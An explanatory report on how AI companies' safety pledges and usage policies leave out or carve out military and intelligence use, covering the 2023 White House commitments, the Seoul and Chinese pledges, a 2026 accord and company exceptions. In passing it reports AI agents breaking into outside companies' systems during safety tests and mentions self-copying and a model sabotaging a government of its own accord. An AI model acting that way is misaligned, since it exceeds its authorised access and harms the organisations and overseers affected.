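# Military and government exemptions in AI companies' safety pledges

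## What company safety pledges are, and the state's several roles

In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined fifteen other AI companies in publicly promising to measure the severe risks of their most capable models and, in the extreme case, not to build or release a model if they could not reduce those risks. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon opened a version of ChatGPT to its staff through GenAI.mil, an internal platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Google's Gemini was already on the platform, and xAI's Grok was added the same day. The developers of all three models had made the May 2024 promise, but the Pentagon had not, and no ministry or armed force is among the signatories.

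OpenAI did not break a promise by doing this. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version, is for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration. In any case, the company had promised to manage the risks of its models, not to take responsibility for what an army does with them. The Pentagon has its own rules about AI, but they are not part of the companies' promise.

A safety pledge is a public, voluntary promise by an AI company about how it will develop or release its models. A carve-out is a gap in a pledge that leaves out government, military or intelligence use, either through a written exception or because the text never mentions it. Companies in both the United States and China have made pledges with carve-outs. The question is what the US or Chinese government can reasonably conclude from pledges by the other country's companies when those pledges do not cover that country's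 state.

### Four kinds of document

The word "commitment" gets attached to four kinds of document, and it is easy to read one as if it were another.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge | Several companies, usually with a government as broker | The companies that sign, by reputation only | Everyone |
| Safety framework | One company | That company, which can revise it | Everyone |
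| Usage policy | One company | Its customers | Everyone |
| Customer contract | The company and the customer | Both of them | The two parties, and the public only where one of them publishes extracts |

Joint pledges of this kind began in the United States in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts fifteen companies in the end, and they meant to follow the commitments only until regulation on the same issues came into force. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) pointed out that the text left open how safety test results would affect decisions to release a model.

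The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, also called the Seoul Commitments, went further on that point. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to decide in advance what they would do when a model reached one, and to publish all this before the next summit, in France. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial archive copy, names no body to enforce the commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by late 2025 eight of the twenty signatories had not published the promised document, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

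That missing document is the safety framework, in which a company sets out procedures for keeping the general promise. It is usually built from if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time if tests show that a model can give a novice real help in making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers that recur most are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a deployment.

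Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework, and laboratories "self-assign the scope of their safety policies", according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). They can also change their commitments later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety. Law has begun to make frameworks slightly more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still set the thresholds themselves.

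Frameworks concern what a model can do, whereas usage policies concern what customers do with it. This difference is crucial for military use. Suppose a company tests a model for help with biological weapons, finds nothing above its threshold and releases it, and a military then uses the model to rank targets for an air strike. The company has complied with its framework, and whether it allows the targeting depends on its usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to anyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, prohibits customers from using them to design weapons or for targeting, fire control or battlefield management. Anthropic monitors for violations and can cut a customer off. It can also rewrite the policy, and it reserves the right to sign contracts with government customers on different terms.

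A contract can therefore replace the usage policy, and it is the document outsiders are least likely to see. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon on classified work. The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes", with limits on autonomous weapons and on the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI keeps control of its technical safeguards, has security-cleared staff involved in the work, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. Readers can examine only the extracts and must trust OpenAI about the rest of the agreement.

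How the customer uses the model is even harder to see, including for the supplier. OpenAI says it will be able to verify that the Pentagon keeps to the limits by running its models only in the cloud and monitoring them itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, and maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

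### Regulator, adviser, customer, developer

Governments have dealings with AI companies in four capacities, often at the same time.

A government acting as regulator can overrule a company's judgement about a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, citing national security, that ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which the company had released to the public with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to a model from OpenAI. Regulators tend to be more lenient with their own armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems that a supplier markets exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

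The adviser's role comes from the pledges themselves. Signatories at Seoul agreed that they should define their risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where they are headquartered. They also agreed to share with these actors details they keep from the public. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, every major American developer now takes part in this testing voluntarily, and CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker guardrails so that it can test for national-security risks.

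The state is also a large customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four companies had signed the Seoul Commitments fourteen months earlier.

Finally, governments build systems themselves. A US Army team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division made an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, by the team's own figures. The Army has also built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that answers recruiters' questions about procedure. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes both tools and shows the military building applications on platforms such as GenAI.mil, which is far from developing a new frontier model. But the pledges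 apply only to the organisations that signed them, so they would not cover a powerful model that an army trained itself.

The state's roles conflict. The home government that advises a company on which risks are intolerable is also a likely buyer of the capabilities that create those risks, and it may regard a capability as a severe risk when others have it but an asset when it has it itself. No public evidence shows that a government has used its advisory role to shift a threshold for this reason, but the incentive exists, and the Seoul text has no rule separating the two roles.

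The state does not always act as one body. On 27 October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US government agencies, agreed a 40 per cent discount on usage of Claude while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a security risk (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal with new GSA*, 2026). Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude.

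### How state use escapes a pledge

Three routes lead out of a pledge: silence in its text, an exception in a contract, and government pressure on a company that refuses.

The Seoul Commitments do not mention military or intelligence customers, so a company that signed them can equip an army without having to make or invoke an exception. Read literally, the commitments still cover the model itself, whoever buys it, so a signatory that sold an army a model above its own intolerable-risk threshold would be in breach. They contain nothing about the buyer's conduct.

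A company makes an exception deliberately and controls its terms. Anthropic, for example, may allow selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis under terms that differ from those for other customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists the criteria, which include the agency's legal authorities, the safeguards against misuse and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. Anthropic itself judges whether these are adequate. Its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance still apply to these customers, and as of March 2026 it limited the arrangement to models at a lower level of its own risk scale.

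The government can put pressure on a company that refuses to grant the exception. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This legal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. The government said it acted because Anthropic could manipulate the software. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic sued over two separate designations, and a federal court in California struck one down in August as unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To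 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations argued in a brief supporting a rehearing that the effect extends beyond one company. They wrote that no developer can keep a promise to build its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes the brief alongside the appeals court majority, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The officials' prediction about other companies would be difficult to test, because a company that softened its terms to avoid the same treatment would have little reason to announce it.

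That difficulty matters to observers abroad. They can check what a pledge leaves out, but they can see an exception only as far as the company publishes it. They learn of government pressure when a company refuses publicly, as Anthropic did. If a company gave way in private, its pledge would keep the same wording and outsiders could not read the contract.

### Companies as stand-ins for countries

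The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the sixteen signatories of the Seoul Commitments as including "representation from the US and China, the world’s two biggest AI powers". Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list that day, so its promise was treated as a sign of China's attitude. The Future of Life Institute does something similar when it lists the failing companies as one each from the US, China and Europe. It also gives companies credit for their country's rules. It explains the grades of Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely by China's regulatory environment, since none of them has published a framework.

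These are the habits of a host government with a success to announce and of a campaigning non-profit, and they do not show how defence planners in Beijing or Washington read the same documents. Planners may well be more sceptical, but they also have little else to read, because governments have promised far less about their own use of AI than companies have about their models, and much of what governments have decided is not public. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence for a related reason: rules in that field often go unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule. The survey does not cover the United States or China, but the problem is at least as great for an outsider studying the Pentagon or the PLA, China's armed forces.

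A Chinese official can learn from OpenAI's safety framework what the company intends to do before it releases a model with dangerous skills in biology or hacking, but not whether the Pentagon would forgo such a model or what it would do with one. An American official has less information about Chinese companies. Zhipu signed a safety pledge in 2024 but has published no framework for carrying it out. The US has also alleged that leading Chinese firms have ties to the military, which Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud deny.

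## What the pledges say about government and military use

The White House arranged one joint pledge by AI companies in July 2023 and another that September. The Seoul Commitments followed in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments that December. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with President Trump. The first four of these five pledges contain no exception for armies or intelligence agencies, and neither do the published extracts of the fifth.

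A pledge can fail to cover military use without mentioning it, because of how it defines a model or a release. A useful test is whether each pledge covers a model version that a company adapts for government use on classified networks and never offers to the public.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of eight commitments, which placed duties only on the companies. In the preface to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the Biden administration announced plans for executive action, legislation and an international code of conduct, but it promised nothing about how federal agencies would use the models.

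The text presents national security as something the companies should protect. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. The testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself. The companies also agreed to guard unreleased model weights, the files that make up a trained model, against theft. The commitments cover models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading examples, and today's flagship models are well above that level.

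The companies promised a detailed red-teaming programme for "all major public releases" and a report on the safety tests for each significant public release. A model that only officials with security clearance can use is hardly a public release, so a company could leave it out of its published reports and still keep to the wording. But the red-teaming promise begins more broadly, covering "models or systems" without mentioning release, and the promise about unreleased weights would plainly cover a classified model. On the most natural reading, the company should test such a model but need not publish the results.

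Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Palantir had long supplied software to the US military and intelligence agencies, which makes the changes to the wording interesting.

The text these companies accepted in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, differs from the July version in two ways that bear on defence work. First, it determines scope by comparing a model with the best model the same company has produced, rather than with those of the whole industry, so a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models would have little within scope. Second, it makes red-teaming and the sharing of safety information subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", a phrase absent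 from the July version. Under it, a confidentiality clause in a defence contract could keep outside testers away from a model or keep their findings from other companies. Nothing in the text shows that the drafters had defence contracts in mind, and the phrase would apply equally to confidentiality clauses imposed by banks or hospitals.

### The Seoul Commitments

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more companies have since joined. Each company pledged to "develop and deploy" its frontier models responsibly. This is broader than the 2023 wording, because installing a model on a classified network is deployment, just as putting it on a website is. The Seoul text therefore covers the government version of a model,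 and no clause exempts any type of customer.

The text's most important limit is its definition of frontier AI. In the copy reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the definition covers only highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It excludes a system trained solely to recognise vehicles in drone footage, however lethal its use, and an older general-purpose model that an army keeps using after more advanced models have surpassed it.

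The rules on thresholds contain a less obvious loophole. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by "deployment contexts" and by the safeguards in place. A company could decide that a model is too dangerous for the general public but acceptable for a few hundred vetted analysts on a closed network, write this into its framework, and comply fully. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since terrorists are much less likely to get help from a model they cannot reach. But this reasoning covers only misuse by outsiders who gain access, not harm from the customer's own purposes, so a company that relied on it would never have to ask what the analysts were doing.

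One clause, under which thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", comes closer to limiting a state. The United States and China are both bound by the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, so a company whose thresholds allowed it to help its own government develop a biological weapon would go against this clause. But "should" is weaker than a requirement. No comparable treaty bans using AI to choose targets, conduct surveillance or hack, which are the uses a defence ministry is most likely to want.

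Otherwise, governments appear in the commitments as helpers. A company's home government (Washington for OpenAI, Beijing for Zhipu) may advise on thresholds, receive unpublished details and evaluate the company's models. Companies can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The fullest account of a model's dangers may therefore go to the government most likely to buy it, while a rival government sees only the public version. Companies must explain how governments take part in assessing their models, if they do, but the commitments require nothing of any government, including those of Britain and South Korea, which announced them.

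### The AIIA Commitments

Zhipu, the lone Chinese signatory at Seoul, also joined the domestic pledge seven months later. Under their familiar names, the seventeen companies in the list that AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces are:

- **Large technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and Volcano Engine, which is part of ByteDance.
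- **AI developers:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime and Zhipu.
- **Security and telecoms:** 360 Security Technology, China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned, so the pledge binds parts of the state's commercial sector, but no ministry or PLA branch signed it.

The companies made six commitments: to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what a model can and cannot do, and fund research on frontier risks. They agreed to test models before "release or update". This wording does not specify public release, so it would cover a government version. Testing of large models should prioritise general abilities, such as reasoning, and performance in critical domains "such as industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". The list omits defence,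 policing, intelligence and public administration, and the text does not mention weapons or national security.

The words "such as" leave the list open, so the omission is not an exemption, and a company that tested a model for military use would be acting in the spirit of the commitment. The omission still matters because a company can complete the testing programme as written without anyone examining how the model behaves in a military setting.

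Adding defence to the list would also have limited effect, because the signatories agreed to "define realistic safety risk baselines" but did not promise to hold back a model that crossed one. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, compares the Chinese pledge with the Seoul Commitments and finds close similarities on red-teaming and transparency. The main difference he finds is that red lines are central to Seoul and largely absent from the Chinese pledge. The Chinese pledge goes into more detail on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may see red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wants AI to boost the economy.

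The Chinese text has no clause about home governments, but the state is more closely involved in this pledge than in the Seoul one. Singer points out that a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it and that the ministry guides the industry alliance behind it. He adds that an earlier pledge from the alliance, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is good evidence that the ministry takes such promises seriously as a step towards regulating companies, but it is not evidence about the armed forces, which answer to a different chain of command.

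### The White House accord of September 2026

The one-page accord's full title is the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. According to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence accord*, it creates no legal obligations, although Trump called it "morally binding". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed at Seoul, are not on the list.

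The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

Trump signed the accord, whereas in 2023 the White House only announced what companies had promised. His signature does not seem to commit the government to anything. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both quote the text at length, and every duty in the passages they quote falls on a company. The opening sentence makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the quoted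 text mentions the Pentagon, intelligence agencies or any other government customer.

The accord covers deployment in general, so it again includes the government version. But its purpose is to make sure that models do what their makers and users want. The companies promised that their models would not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", in response to a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during safety tests. The promise does not apply when a military cyber unit tells a model to break into a foreign network, because the unit intends the break-in.

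Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method for the outside audit, which leaves each company to make its own arrangements. An auditor without security clearance could not inspect a model on a classified network, and the extracts contain no provision for this. A company could meet the third layer by having an auditor examine only the public model.

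### Which dangers the safety frameworks describe

The scope of the Seoul promise depends on the dangers each company wrote into its own framework. Most frameworks are written with the same sort of person in mind. In the thresholds that METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to novices, and Google DeepMind's concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". Meta describes small cells with low or moderate skills, then well-resourced groups of experts, and finally a group "with extensive resources" that speeds up work on a new biological agent. xAI divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control. A state laboratory could fit Meta's last description, but Meta does not name one.

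Anthropic once had a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs", which it added in March 2025, according to the list of versions in Anthropic (2026). The worry was presumably about smaller countries gaining what the great powers already have, since neither the American nor the Chinese state is moderately resourced.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, no longer uses that wording. It refers instead to a "well-resourced team" that could use a model in place of the world's few leading specialists to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The changelog does not explain why Anthropic removed the reference to a state programme. A government laboratory could still count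 as such a team, but readers now have to infer this.

The policy does treat states as possible thieves of model weights, and Anthropic wants its security to withstand the best-resourced attackers in the world once its models can automate AI research. It also treats governments as possible victims, because Anthropic expects that a model working inside a government might one day carry out sabotage of its own accord.

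One passage could apply to a state as the dangerous customer. Anthropic says that once models can automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, developers should show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product. Read literally, this includes the Pentagon. But it is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The policy also limits catastrophe to harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a threshold far above an air strike that kills civilians.

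OpenAI's framework defines its "Critical" cyber threshold the same way whether a criminal or a signals intelligence agency is using the model. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then its forthcoming model. Ignoring who the user is has the advantage that the company cannot lower a model's rating by choosing a friendly customer. But the capabilities that define this level are also almost exactly what a military cyber unit would want to buy.

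### Government versions and trusted users

The frameworks are clearer about whether a company tests a government version of a model than about whether it applies the same safeguards to it. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as METR quotes it, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development, whatever the plans for release. A model built only for the Pentagon would have to meet the same requirements. But OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently", so it could judge that a vetted customer needs fewer safeguards than the public.

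Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, which are filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Its policy explicitly allows some "trusted users" to be exempted from them, subject to access controls. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would vet such partners for their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, and gave safety testing as an example. The current policy does not mention government agencies in connection with these exemptions or identify who holds one. An agency could qualify on the same terms as a university laboratory, since the provision depends on Anthropic's trust in the user.

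Public reporting is the part of the pledges most likely to leave out government versions of a model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must cover all "publicly deployed" models and some that the company uses internally. On a plain reading, a model that runs only on classified networks belongs to neither group, though Anthropic can include it voluntarily. The company may also redact passages to comply with "national security restrictions" or with contracts. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to give a brief reason.

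Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. This would include a large agreement with the Pentagon. The review is a useful check, but it is internal, and Anthropic is not required to publish the result.

The table compares how the texts apply to government versions of models. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

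| Document | Date | Who is bound | State use mentioned | Effect on a government version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first set | July 2023 | Seven US companies | No; national security is a risk to test for | Detailed testing and reports cover public releases only |
| White House commitments, second set | September 2023 | Eight more companies | No | As above, and contracts can limit testing and information sharing |
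| Seoul Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Home governments advise and receive information; no customer is exempt | Covered if the model is at the frontier |
| AIIA Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | No | Testing before release, with no promise to hold a model back |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Six US companies | Not in the published extracts | Controls cover deployment but not what the customer intends |
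| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic | State-backed users, in a recommendation to the industry | Thresholds apply; trusted users can have exemptions; public reports may leave it out |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | April 2025 | OpenAI | Not in its weapons or cyber thresholds | Thresholds apply whoever the customer is |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | In force December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Not in its weapons threshold | Thresholds depend on the model's capabilities |
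| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | In force December 2025 | Meta | Not in its biological and chemical scenarios | Thresholds depend on the help a model gives to an attacker |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | In force December 2025 | xAI | Not in its two risk categories | Thresholds rely heavily on benchmark scores |

### How companies have applied the wording

The published evidence of what companies do with these texts is thin, and most of it comes from the companies.

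OpenAI has shown that a threshold can take effect before a model has any customers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and its tests of Astra raised the possibility of a "Critical" rating, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so Version 2 describes what the company promised until the summer of 2026. A new version could treat government customers differently.

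In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic introduced a set of models for agencies that work in classified environments and said that they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. If so, Anthropic tests models that its Risk Reports need not cover, which is more than the wording of its pledges strictly requires. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. The statement also covers only testing, and a government model could go through the same tests as the public one and still refuse fewer requests.

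Anthropic's page of usage-policy exceptions limits which models intelligence agencies may use under special terms. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains no such rule, so Anthropic could drop the limit without changing its safety framework.

None of this suggests that the signatories ever thought their pledges barred military work. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He listed as achievements that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks and the first to supply custom models to national security customers. The two limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came from the company's own terms and do not appear in the 2023 commitments, the Seoul text, the AIIA text or the published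 extracts of the accord.

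## How US companies opened their models to defence and intelligence agencies

The joint pledges did not bar military work, so the published limits on it were those each company had set for itself. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four companies loosened theirs. OpenAI deleted a ban on military use by its customers, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions to their customer rules for governments, and Google withdrew a promise not to build weapons in its own projects. All four signed the Seoul Commitments, and none had to alter that pledge or its own safety framework to make the change.

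### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version that replaced it dropped "military and warfare" and told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI had not announced it, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the 10 January revision only as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

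OpenAI's old ban covered all "military and warfare" use, however harmless, so an officer who used ChatGPT to draft a purchase order was arguably in breach. The new ban covers harmful uses, so it allows the purchase order. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who co-wrote a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of military use, saw a move from safety towards legality. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, including developing weapons.

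OpenAI said it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build tools for securing open-source software. A spokesperson told Army Technology, a trade publication, that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work. The old wording did cast doubt on the project, but OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it allowed all military work that does not involve weapons or harm. It is uncertain how far the old policy had restrained anyone, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban.

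OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from 3 October 2025, prohibit use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". As written, this is stricter than the January 2024 text, which let an army use ChatGPT for paperwork without asking permission. The version in force since 20 November 2026 extends the rule to law enforcement and allows OpenAI to grant "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", each covering one partner, one use and one set of conditions.

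OpenAI's current policy also bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", but it refers readers to the *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, under which uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate much of the targeting process need closer scrutiny. Offensive military operations are not ruled out as a category either. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or oversight. Its definition of human judgement does not require a person to approve every action, but people must decide the conditions in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time.

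In less than three years, OpenAI went from prohibiting "military and warfare" uses to adopting principles that do not rule out offensive operations. It has been more open about the later step, describing the principles as "an evolution in our approach".

### How Anthropic's exception works

In June 2024 Anthropic made two of its Claude 3 models available through an Amazon marketplace for US intelligence agencies. At the same time it announced "a set of contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for selected government agencies. Its examples of permitted uses were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and providing early warning of military activity, which could give diplomats time to prevent it.

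Suppose an agency wants Claude to search foreign communications for signs that an army is about to invade its neighbour.

1. The agency starts from the public rules. Under Anthropic's standard terms for sales to US agencies through the reseller Carahsoft, customers may use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy. Anthropic restricts surveillance, tracking and profiling, so the agency cannot assume that the policy permits its project.
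2. The same policy contains a way out. Anthropic may agree different limits with a government customer, suited to its "public mission and legal authorities". An earlier version of the policy contains the same clause, so the power to make exceptions has been public for some time.
3. Anthropic decides whether to use that power. The test is whether the contract's restrictions and safeguards are, "in Anthropic's judgment", adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. Besides the agency's legal authorities, safeguards and oversight, Anthropic considers how well its models suit the task and how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company.
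4. The two sides sign. For this customer, the contract now sets the limits, and the public policy stays exactly as it was.

The exceptions page does not list the agencies with tailored contracts, promise to announce new ones, or provide for outside review of Anthropic's judgement. A contract that changes what an agency may do can therefore take effect without any notice. By contrast, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave customers a month's notice of several revisions to its general rules in August 2025. One revision reworded the rules on law enforcement, though Anthropic said the new wording did not change what was allowed or prohibited.

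Anthropic's 2024 announcement left in place its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. On 16 March 2026, the page also listed domestic surveillance. That month, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute partly about domestic surveillance. Anthropic does not explain the addition, which may only spell out what the words "all other restrictions" already covered.

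Both versions limit the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on the scale Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's dangers. For foreign intelligence work, a published document sets out what is allowed, what remains banned and how powerful the model may be, which makes this arrangement more public than most between AI companies and spy agencies.

It is less clear whether the exceptions page describes the limits of every contract. It gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example, and the clause in the Usage Policy would allow Anthropic to tailor other restrictions too. The company's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that it had done so. If the ban on "the design or use of weapons" had still applied in full to the Pentagon, Anthropic would hardly have needed to fight for a narrower ban on fully autonomous weapons. When Amodei defended the possible use of Claude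 in a strike on Iran, he also relied on the fact that a human had made the final decision, and did not cite a general ban on use with weapons. This remains an inference without seeing the contract, but a foreign ministry that read only the exceptions page could easily underestimate what Anthropic had agreed to.

### A military ban that Meta left in place

Meta announced its exception in a November 2024 blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that Meta was making its Llama models available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the contractors that support them. He said Lockheed Martin was using Llama to generate code and analyse data, and Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was adapting it for missions such as "planning operations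 and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The other partners included Anduril, Palantir, Booz Allen and Leidos. NDTV reported that Meta also opened Llama to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

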